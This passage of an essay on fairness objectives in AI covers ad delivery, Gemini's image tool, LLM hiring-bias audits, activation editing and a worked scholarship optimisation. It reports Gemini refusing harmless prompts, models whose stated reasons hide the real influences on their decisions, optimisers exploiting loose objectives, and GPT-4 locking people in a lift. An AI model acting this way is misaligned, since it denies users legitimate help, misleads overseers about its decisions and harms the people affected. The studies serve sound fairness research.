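The settlement does not forbid levelling down. Suppose a landlord's advertisement would reach 600 men and 400 women from an audience with 1,000 of each.

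| Result | Men reached | Women reached |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness target | 600 | 400 |
| Men lose, women stay the same | 400 | 400 |
| Both lose | 350 | 350 |
| Women gain, men stay the same | 600 | 600 |

If each person sees the advertisement once, the last three results all have a variance of zero.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods produce equality by making some groups worse off, and that researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify this harm. This is clearest in medicine. If a scan finds 90 of 100 tumours in one group and 70 of 100 in another, a hospital can equalise the rates by missing 20 more tumours in the first group, which helps nobody. The paper instead proposes minimum rates for every group. For the landlord's advertisement, a minimum of 500 people of each sex would rule out the middle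 two rows of the table but allow 600 men and 500 women.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general problem the levelling-down objection: if equality is good in itself, then it is in one way better for everyone to be blind than for only some people to be. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that implication, arguing that an unequal outcome can be unfair, and worse in that respect, even if it is worse for nobody. An egalitarian can agree with him and still not want the hospital to miss more tumours, because people's welfare also matters and can outweigh the gain in equality.

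There is also a more practical reply for housing, where the people who see an advertisement are competing for the same flat. If each of them has the same chance of getting it, the chance that a woman gets it rises from 40 to 50 per cent when the number of men reached falls from 600 to 400, so women gain even though no more of them see the advertisement. This argument doesn't work for the scan, because diagnosing one patient takes nothing from another. It is also weaker when both groups shrink, since 50 women in the third row never hear about the flat.

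Levelling up would avoid the dilemma, but Meta or its advertisers would have to pay for it. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that VRS not reduce an advertisement's total impressions, or changing how Meta sets prices so that it shares the cost with advertisers. Meta could meet the impressions requirement by showing the advertisement to the same people more often, so it would be safer to require a minimum number of different people in each group.

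## Fairness given to language and image models as an instruction

Meta's fairness target was a number that an outside firm could check. Developers of language and image models more often write the aim as an instruction, such as "show a range of people" or "do not discriminate", and leave the model to interpret it for each request.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Three weeks later the company stopped it from generating any images of people. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show white people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

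Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the generator so that someone who simply asked for football players might see people of several ethnicities. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

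Showing varied people makes sense when a prompt leaves their ethnicity open, but a prompt for German soldiers in 1943 largely determines it. Variety was also a proxy for benefit to a group. If the aim was to help people who rarely see anyone like themselves in pictures of doctors or footballers, an image of a Black Nazi doesn't help them, even though it would raise any measure of variety.

Google promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on. That August, it began restoring images of people with a newer image model, at first for paying users. A similar fault could still appear in Gemini's text. When researchers asked Gemini in January 2025 for actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes, it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch first.

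### How a fairness aim reaches a model

The simplest way to give a model a fairness objective is through a system instruction, which is text that the developer places before every user's request. A word such as "diverse" or "unbiased" in that instruction is shorthand for a much longer aim with many exceptions, and the model has to infer the exceptions.

Developers also use human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Since nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, commonly fitted so that

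$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The main model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If raters liked answers that included a promise to judge everyone on merit, that promise raises the score whether or not the decision is fair. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with fair-sounding text as the measure.

The reward model scores one answer at a time, but a gap between groups appears only across many answers. Suppose a model screens 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, with one name common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. It invites 500 of the applicants with Black-associated names to interview and 420 of those with white-associated names, and gives a polite, job-related reason every time. A rater could reasonably approve each of the 2,000 answers, even though the invitation rates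 differ by 8 percentage points.

Google's account of Gemini mentions "tuning" without explaining which of these routes it used.

### Testing whether models know when groups differ

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests wrongly reward models for ignoring group differences. They reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them that way. Yet the law and common sense often require people to notice such differences. For example, an American shop that bans headwear can tell a job applicant to take off a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab.

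The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum from a given country, and four depend on values, such as whether an insult does more harm when it matches a stereotype. In each set, the right answer singles out one group in half the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. For example, a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews for executive director, but most employers are not allowed to consider religion.

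Two scores summarise the results. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number on which it wrongly treats the groups alike. $F$ is the number of questions on which it singles out a group when it should have treated both alike. Then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+F}$$

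Guessing gives a score of about one third on each kind of question. A model needs high scores on both, as these invented results for 1,000 questions of each kind illustrate.

| Prompt | Correctly singles out a group | Wrongly singles out a group | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Ignore group differences" | 400 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
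| "Remember that groups differ" | 900 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added four instructions that earlier papers had recommended for reducing bias, such as a request for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes. On three of the larger models, these instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. On the questions about values, instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but generally lowered contextual awareness,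 because the models also singled out groups when they shouldn't have.

This is good evidence that a single general instruction mostly changes how often a model distinguishes between groups, and does little to improve its judgement about when it should. The scores call for more caution, because the legal questions come from only 66 scenarios, reworded many times, and some of the value questions have disputed answers. One set counts a model as wrong if it answers that no extra effort is needed to recruit Black management analysts, an answer many Americans would give. Much stronger models have also appeared since 2024.

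### Hiring tests that look like real hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an instruction not to discriminate can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. They asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex, such as names. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. The models treated the groups almost equally when the prompts contained little other detail.

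The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps were about 12 points.

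When gaps appeared, they always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing those phrases left the gaps about as large.

This preference would be a poor way to help Black and female applicants. Nobody chose its size, which depended on details as irrelevant as the wording of a careers page. It also reaches only people whose files reveal their group. When the researchers removed names and added a college affiliation instead, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges. A Black applicant with a name like Emily Baker and a degree from a mostly white university may not benefit at all.

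### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented texts about people of each group and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, with some rescaling. The result is a direction $u$ that separates the groups.
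3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint.

For an activation $v$, the last step is

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If text about Black people averages 1 and text about white people averages 3, the edit moves every résumé to 2. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of the model.

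The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked on the college affiliations, though the researchers had found the direction using other signs of race. Unlike leaving out a column for sex, the edit weakens the model's inference about a person's group, whatever that inference is based on. It also sets no parity target, so the model has no incentive to favor long hair, unlike the blind hiring classifier.

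On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the four edited models lost about a point or less and the fourth lost 3.7 points. That test wouldn't show whether an edited model can still explain why a hijab differs from a baseball cap. An employer also needs access to a model's internals to edit it, which the companies that sell the strongest models don't usually provide.

### Newer models and the reasons they give

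Audits from 2026 suggest that bias based on names has shrunk in some models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in racially distinctive names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment on large American employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

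Karvonen and Marks' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on that audit's null findings, because its prompts named a real firm and job but contained no culture descriptions or limits on numbers. Many of the models were also small or low-cost versions. In November, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reported little or no name-based bias in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with protected castes. It also reported that the models' decisions often didn't match the reasons given for them.

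Because of mismatches like this, reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the signs of race or sex changed. The model never mentioned race or sex as a reason.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for hidden influences on language models' decisions. One language model suggests features that might affect a decision, and software creates two versions of each application, with and without the feature. The method flags a feature if it changes decisions significantly but the model rarely cites it when the decision flips. In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, every hidden effect of sex favoured women and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of the hiring effects were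 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when applicants belonged to a minority religion, and the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

Other hidden effects could cancel these preferences for the people who most need help. When Gemma 3 12B assessed loans, it favoured women by 2.1 points and applicants with good English by 3.5. If the two effects add up, a woman with weak English does worse than an otherwise identical man with good English. An audit by sex alone would show a preference for women, but women who write well would get most of the benefit.

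Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which doesn't show whether the background affected the decision. If raters penalise any mention of race, training could also stop the model from mentioning race without stopping race from influencing its decisions. Comparing decisions on matched applications avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on the model's explanations.

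### Learning the exceptions from mistakes

In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested a way to make instructions more specific. They started with a short written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and a language model that applied it to posts. A stronger model used the first model's mistakes to write a "playbook" of about ten extra rules. The playbook lists exceptions before prohibitions, and every rule includes a condition under which it does not apply. For example, one rule allows identity terms in friendly talk within a group, unless the post is hostile to that group. The model applying the policy must cite the rule it used. During training, the method keeps rules that reliably fix errors, rewrites rules that cause new errors and deletes unnecessary rules.

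The playbook also has a fairness constraint. The subgroup false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts mentioning a protected group that the model wrongly labels as hate speech. With the playbook, that rate should satisfy

$$\text{rate with playbook} \leq \text{rate with policy alone} + 0.10$$

| Test | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy, with playbook | Subgroup false positives, policy alone | Subgroup false positives, with playbook |
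|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (500 posts) | 60.2% | 68.6% | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames (350 posts) | 73.1% | 80.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% |

The improvement on HateXplain is large, and the same playbook helped two other models that were not used in its training. But the constraint doesn't explain the improvement, since it would have allowed the rate to rise to 50.9 per cent. A limit set relative to the original system's performance is loosest where that system was worst. The limit also covers all the protected groups together, so it can be met while one group still fares badly. The model still mislabelled 7 of the 11 non-hateful posts that mentioned Jewish people, down from 9.

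On Social Bias Frames, where the original policy mostly missed subtle prejudice, the playbook added prohibitions and caught more of it, but the false-alarm rate rose by 11.1 points, just over the limit. That is three extra mistakes among 27 posts, so it may be chance. The limit was also soft, because when the method ranked candidate playbooks, it subtracted only a quarter of a point from the main accuracy score for each point over the limit.

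Moderators can check the rule citations, and people appealing a decision can dispute them. Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that the model reports the citations itself, so a citation doesn't prove which rule caused a decision. But they find that changing a rule mostly affects the decisions that cited it, which is better evidence than the citation alone. Their tests covered online posts and consumer contracts, and a playbook for hiring might work less well.

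### What to put in words and what to put in a formula

A written instruction can state a purpose and its exceptions. Google could have instructed its image model to show people of varied ethnicities when a prompt leaves ethnicity open, and to be accurate when the prompt or history determines it. A parity formula can't make this distinction, because someone has to sort the prompts before applying it. A written instruction can also guide a model in cases its author didn't foresee, provided the model interprets the purpose well enough.

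A formula can set a limit on results across many decisions. Karvonen and Marks' four warnings against discrimination were clear enough, but none of them specified how large a gap would count as failure. A formula can also forbid levelling down. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, require that a fairness method leave no group with a higher error rate than it had before:

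$$\text{error}_a(\text{new model}) \leq \text{error}_a(\text{old model}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Researchers found that large models that interpret images still perform unequally across groups, and that making the models bigger helps little. A hospital that missed more tumours in one group to match its miss rate in another would break the researchers' rule, even if its instructions sounded fair.

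Checking a numerical limit takes many cases. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applications in 5.8 per cent of pairs. At that rate, an employer would need about 2,200 independent matched pairs to measure the gap to within 1 percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The employer would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since even a new paragraph about company culture may bring the gap back.

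## Writing the objective for one scholarship programme, clause by clause

An invented scholarship programme illustrates most of these problems. A foundation has 100 awards of $10,000 each and 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom belong to a group that has long had worse schools than everyone else. Of those 300, 100 come from better-off families and 200 from poorer ones. The foundation's stated purpose is to help members of the group go to university when poverty would otherwise keep them out. An optimiser chooses the winners to maximise the total score.

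| Score | Outsiders | Better-off members | Poorer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| 85–89 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| 80–84 | 120 | 10 | 8 |
| Below 80 | 400 | 63 | 189 |

On scores alone, everyone with 90 or more wins, so the awards go to 80 outsiders, 19 better-off members and 1 poorer member.

### At least 30 awards

The foundation's opening draft is "at least 30 awards to the group". If $s_i$ is an applicant's score, $x_i$ is 1 for a winner and 0 for anyone else, and $G$ is the group, the optimiser has to solve

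$$\max \sum_i s_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 100, \quad \sum_{i \in G} x_i \geq 30$$

It takes the 70 best outsiders and the 30 best members. Of those 30 members, 27 are better-off and 3 are poorer. Better-off members have a 27 per cent chance of an award, while poorer members have a 1.5 per cent chance. The foundation has met its target without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

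The wording also leaves open whether members who would have won anyway count towards the 30. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) describes both rules in use. Quotas that cut across caste categories are minimum guarantees, so these members count. Caste quotas are "over and above" what members win in open competition, so they don't. Under an over-and-above rule, the foundation would first give 70 awards to the highest scorers of any background and then 30 more to the group, for totals of 56 outsiders, 35 better-off members and 9 poorer ones. (When awards run out partway through a score band, this calculation and the later ones divide the remaining awards in proportion to each group's numbers in the band.) The foundation wants a minimum guarantee, so its clause should specify that every award to a member counts towards the 30.

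### Testing membership

If applicants only have to tick a box to claim membership, ten false claims can defeat the objective. Suppose ten of the 80 top-scoring outsiders tick it. The 100 highest scorers then include 30 people who say they belong to the group, so the optimiser can again select 80 outsiders, 19 better-off members and 1 poorer one.

The foundation therefore adds a membership test that may accept at most 5 per cent of false claimants and reject at most 2 per cent of real members. In the worst case, all 700 outsiders claim membership and 35 pass, including 4 in the top score band and 5 in the next. Six of the 30 reserved awards then go to outsiders, and the totals become 76, 22 and 2. The test also rejects six real members, though probably at most one of them would have won.

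Outsiders are only 10 per cent of the people who pass, but they get 20 per cent of the reserved awards because they tend to have higher scores. Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, describe an extreme version, in which nearly all the top candidates labelled as members of one group really belong to the other. They find that enforcing a fairness rule without allowing for wrong labels can make the result less fair than having no rule. Their remedy is to estimate each person's probability of membership, $q_i$, taking their score into account. The foundation's rule becomes

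$$\sum_i q_i x_i \geq 30$$

In the top band, 20 of the 24 people who pass are real members, so $q_i$ is 0.83. In the next band, 10 of the 15 are, so it is 0.67. The optimiser now has to give awards to all 39 to reach an expected 30 real members, which brings the totals back to 70, 27 and 3. The foundation would have to check a sample of high scorers thoroughly to estimate these probabilities. But even a perfect membership test leaves the poorer members with three awards.

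### Reaching the poorer members

The foundation could bar better-off members from the reserved awards, as India's creamy layer rule does. They could still compete with outsiders for the other 70, and the totals would be 57, 13 and 30. But a family just over the income limit would lose all its help.

A gentler option is a sliding weight, with the foundation adding up to 10 points for low income. In this simplified example, every poorer member gets all 10. This lifts the ten poorer members who scored between 80 and 89 into the top band and changes the awards to 70, 19 and 11.

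Better-off members can get round this clause by hiding their income. If the eight who scored 85 to 89 all did so, they would rise to between 95 and 99, above the poorer members who rose from the low 80s. In the worst case, they would take eight awards from poorer members and bring back the split of 27 and 3. Even if nobody cheats, the bonus does not guarantee poorer members any awards, because better-off families can pay for coaching that raises their children's scores.

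The foundation next requires at least 20 awards for the poorer subgroup, matching its two-thirds share of the group. The optimiser picks the 20 highest-scoring poorer members and gives the other 80 awards to the top scorers among everyone else, for totals of 65, 15 and 20. The bonus no longer affects these totals, though it could still help the poorest applicants within the subgroup if it varied with income. Nine of the 20 poorer winners scored below 80 and may need extra teaching. The minimum relies on the same income records as the bonus, so the income check needs its own error limits.

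### Counting what students receive

So far, every award counts as one, whatever it is worth to the student. The foundation could meet the floor by paying the poorer winners 500 dollars each. A less obvious problem is that universities may cut the poorer winners' existing grants by 8,000 dollars when a 10,000-dollar scholarship arrives. The 20 poorer winners would then gain 2,000 dollars each, while the other 80, who had no grants to lose, would gain the full 10,000. The poorer winners would hold a fifth of the awards but receive less than 5 per cent of the benefit. An award's face value can therefore mislead, as can the value of a contract signed by a front company.

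The new clause counts an award towards a floor only if it leaves the student at least 8,000 dollars better off. If the universities agree not to reduce existing grants, the totals stay at 65, 15 and 20, and the poorer winners' combined gain rises from 40,000 to 200,000 dollars. If the universities refuse, the optimiser can get round the clause by passing over strong applicants who have grants and choosing weaker ones who don't.

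The choice of measure matters even if nobody games it. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, describe a bank that gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 from each default, so it lends only to people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Scaled up to 420 applicants in each of two groups, their example looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
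|---|---|---|
| Loans with no fairness rule | 280 | 140 |
| Good borrowers, and how many get loans | 245, of whom 210 | 140, of whom 140 |
| Loans after the rule | 280 | 120 |

Everyone who gets a loan benefits equally, so group B is worse off. But the regulator measures benefit by the share of good borrowers who get loans, and on that measure group B is ahead. The bank can equalise the shares most cheaply by refusing 20 good borrowers in group B. Ben-Porat and his co-authors prove that this kind of equal-benefit rule can't harm the worse-off group if the regulator's measure correctly identifies that group. Their proof covers two groups and a bank that can use group membership.

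Before it adopts a measure, the foundation can check whether that measure would reveal the gap that exists with no objective. In that case, poorer members win one award per 200 applicants and outsiders win 80 per 700, so a measure of money gained per applicant correctly puts poorer members behind. If the foundation instead measured the share of applicants with 90 or more who win, every group would be at 100 per cent and there would seem to be no problem.

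### The no-harm condition

The foundation also wants to rule out levelling down. Under Tan and colleagues' no-harm condition, a fairness method may not raise any group's error rate. To apply it, they compared a range of methods with a model trained only for accuracy, using seven image datasets with tasks such as recognising malignant skin lesions. Many fairness methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned baseline. GapReg, which directly penalises differences between groups, did not improve results for both groups on any of the seven test sets, and it made both groups worse off on five. Another method, DFR, met the condition on all seven datasets when assessed on the validation data, which the researchers had also used to choose among models, but on only two when assessed on new test data.

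Only RandAugment helped both groups on all seven test sets. It trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images and has no fairness objective. In its average results, the accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven. A method can therefore satisfy the no-harm condition without making the groups more equal.

Accuracy can rise for everyone at once, but the number of awards cannot. Scores alone produce totals of 80, 19 and 1, so if no group could receive fewer awards than that, the poorer members could never gain any. The foundation therefore limits the condition to the group it wants to help. For each subgroup $g$ of the target group, the number of awards $n_g$ must satisfy

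$$n_g(\text{with the objective}) \geq n_g(\text{on scores alone})$$

It also forbids reducing the total number of awards or their value. Better-off members now keep the 19 awards they would have won anyway, and the totals become 61, 19 and 20. Protecting those awards is defensible, because otherwise four better-off members would lose awards under an objective that names their own group. But outsiders also lose awards, and the stated purpose concerns poverty, so the foundation could reasonably leave this protection out.

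The foundation can get around the condition by choosing a low baseline. If it uses an old scoring system under which only 12 better-off members would have won, it can cut their awards to 12 and still report no harm.

### Merit order within each group

Under a merit-order clause, nobody may win ahead of a higher-scoring member of the same subgroup. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, call this in-group fairness. If $a_v$ is the lowest winning score in group $v$ and $b_v$ is the highest losing score, it requires

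$$b_v \leq a_v$$

The totals stay at 61, 19 and 20, but the foundation can no longer pass over strong poorer applicants for having grants. It has to persuade their universities not to cut the grants.

When each applicant belongs to only one group, an optimiser that maximises scores keeps to merit order without a special clause, as *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes. Trouble starts when groups overlap. Yang and colleagues give an example with 12 candidates for four committee seats, which must go to two men and two women and include at least one white, one Black and one Asian candidate. The scores are:

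| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee with the highest total, 373, consists of the two white men, the Black woman with 90 and the Asian woman with 86. It passes over the two best women and the best Black and Asian candidates. A committee with scores of 99, 96, 91 and 86 includes the best woman and one of the two best Black candidates, for a total only one point lower. Checking whether a set of overlapping floors can be met is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary software handles reasonably large examples quickly.

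India had a similar problem for 25 years. Its Supreme Court's rule for combining caste quotas with others, such as those for women, sometimes gave a position to a general-category candidate over a higher-scoring candidate from a protected class. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021) reports that the court has since withdrawn the rule and prohibited such results.

If the foundation later wants a floor for women, it could divide the poorer subgroup into women and men, each with its own floor. *Diversity as Majorization* (2026) offers some support for this approach. When each person has a single type, it derives minimum and maximum numbers of people to select from each type that lead to a selection no alternative can beat on both diversity and merit.

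A merit-order clause can't protect against a bad score. If the foundation started giving points for unpaid internships, applicants who could afford to work without pay would move up the ranking, and every award would still follow merit order.

### An audit on unseen groups and data

An optimiser can often change who benefits with little effect on accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that models trained on the same data usually differed by less than 5 per cent in accuracy but often by about 20 per cent in disparate impact. The foundation therefore requires an outside auditor to test the system each year on new applicants, using some attributes that the optimiser and its designers did not have.

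Suppose half of the 200 poorer applicants live in rural areas, but the auditor finds that only one of the 20 poorer winners does. If where applicants lived made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in 100,000. This might be because rural schools don't teach the advanced courses that earn extra points. The foundation could correct the scores or reserve ten of the 20 awards for rural applicants. Either way, the totals would stay at 61, 19 and 20.

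The audit has to use fresh data because a single test can make a model look fairer than it is, as happened in the Boston mortgage experiment. American courts expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is more than chance. Black and colleagues, who ran the experiment, argue persuasively that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. The remaining way to evade the audit is to learn what the auditor checks and correct only that, so the auditor should change some of the attributes each year.

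The full objective now has eight clauses.

| Clause | Outsiders | Better-off members | Poorer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 awards go to the group, including members who would have won anyway | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| A test with published error limits decides membership, and winners count by their probability of being members | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Low income adds up to 10 points | 70 | 19 | 11 |
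| At least 20 awards go to poorer members | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| An award counts only if the student gains at least 8,000 dollars | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| No subgroup of the target group wins fewer awards than on scores alone, and the total number and value of awards do not fall | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| Within each subgroup, higher scores come first | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| An outside auditor tests new applicants and unseen attributes every year | 61 | 19 | 20 |

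### Where the clauses conflict with the law

Most of these clauses require the foundation to know who belongs to the group. If the law forbids it to use membership, it can't apply separate thresholds and has to rely on a proxy such as home district. Suppose 80 per cent of poorer members live in certain districts, along with 20 per cent of better-off members and 10 per cent of outsiders. If the foundation reserves 46 awards for those districts, the totals are about 74, 17 and 9, so the group gets only 26 awards. Awards also no longer follow merit order, because about six better-off members who scored 90 or more miss out for living elsewhere, while members with scores in the low 80s win.

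The foundation's approach would be familiar in India, where public institutions openly use caste and rank candidates by merit within each reserved category. European Union law has a separate concept of positive action, and *The Neutrality Fallacy* examines when fairness interventions in algorithms fall under it.

In the United States, the clauses would be risky if the group were racial and the foundation or its partner universities took federal money. *DOJ Memo Says Minority Scholarships, Diverse Slates Unlawful* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes the Justice Department's July 2025 guidance as pressure to cut back scholarships that refer to race or gender. The district version might also be risky, because *Justice Department Declares DEI Unlawful* (Alonso, 2025) reports that the guidance treats recruitment aimed at areas where most people belong to minorities as a possible stand-in for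 race. A scholarship for poor applicants of every background would avoid both problems, but it couldn't guarantee the group any awards.

### How far the comparison with courts holds

The clauses borrow heavily from legal cases, but a formula has to spell out things that a legal rule can leave unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward to an employment contract, since neither can cover every situation. If a contract pays someone to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, they will walk around it, because they know that courts, employers and people in general treat breaking it as wrong. A robot with a reward only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Similarly, a clerk told to give 20 awards to poorer students would expect trouble for paying them one dollar each, but an optimiser could do exactly that unless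 a clause forbids it.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose designers also can't define the right reward for every possible answer. Adding clauses therefore improves an objective but can't make it complete.

Courts can also ask why someone acted, as American judges did when they looked for the Virginia school board's motive. An optimiser has no comparable motive to examine, though its designers do. Courts hear individuals, and the facts about Ibson Shah's parents made the flaw in India's salary rule easy to see. If an applicant's father died last month, that fact won't be in an optimiser's data unless someone records it. A family trying to get into a quota may have only one or two ideas, but there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 winners from 1,000 applicants, and an optimiser can find the one that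 best exploits the formula without checking them one by one.

Some researchers want to bring legal methods into the AI system itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that legal interpretation could clarify ambiguous instructions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show the need for this by asking GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. When told of a deadly virus outbreak, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. The researchers then tested two legal remedies on 5,000 real-world scenarios. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, and the other was to tell models which method of interpretation to use. Both made a panel of interpreters agree more often. More agreement would make decisions more predictable, but interpreters can agree on a reading that defeats a rule's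 purpose.

The best reply to these objections is that people can build the missing protections around an optimiser. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a third party fill them when they know more. The foundation could hold back five awards for appeals, decided by people who can take a father's death into account. It could also make the objective expire after three years unless the trustees renew it, and publish a reason for every clause. Reasons matter because designers make moral choices when they pick a fairness method, and Weerts and colleagues question whether designers have the authority to make those choices alone.

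These protections could work faster than a court. India's 2004 letter on parental salaries misdirected officials for more than two decades before the Supreme Court ruled against it, whereas the foundation could change a clause and rerun the optimiser the same day. But it should usually wait until the next round to apply the change, to avoid taking awards from students who have already accepted them.

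Rejected applicants see only their own result, so they may not know they have grounds to appeal, and better-off families are more likely to have the time and confidence to try. If those families won all five appeal awards, appeals would bring back some of the capture that the subgroup floor was meant to prevent. The auditor should therefore count appeals by subgroup as well.
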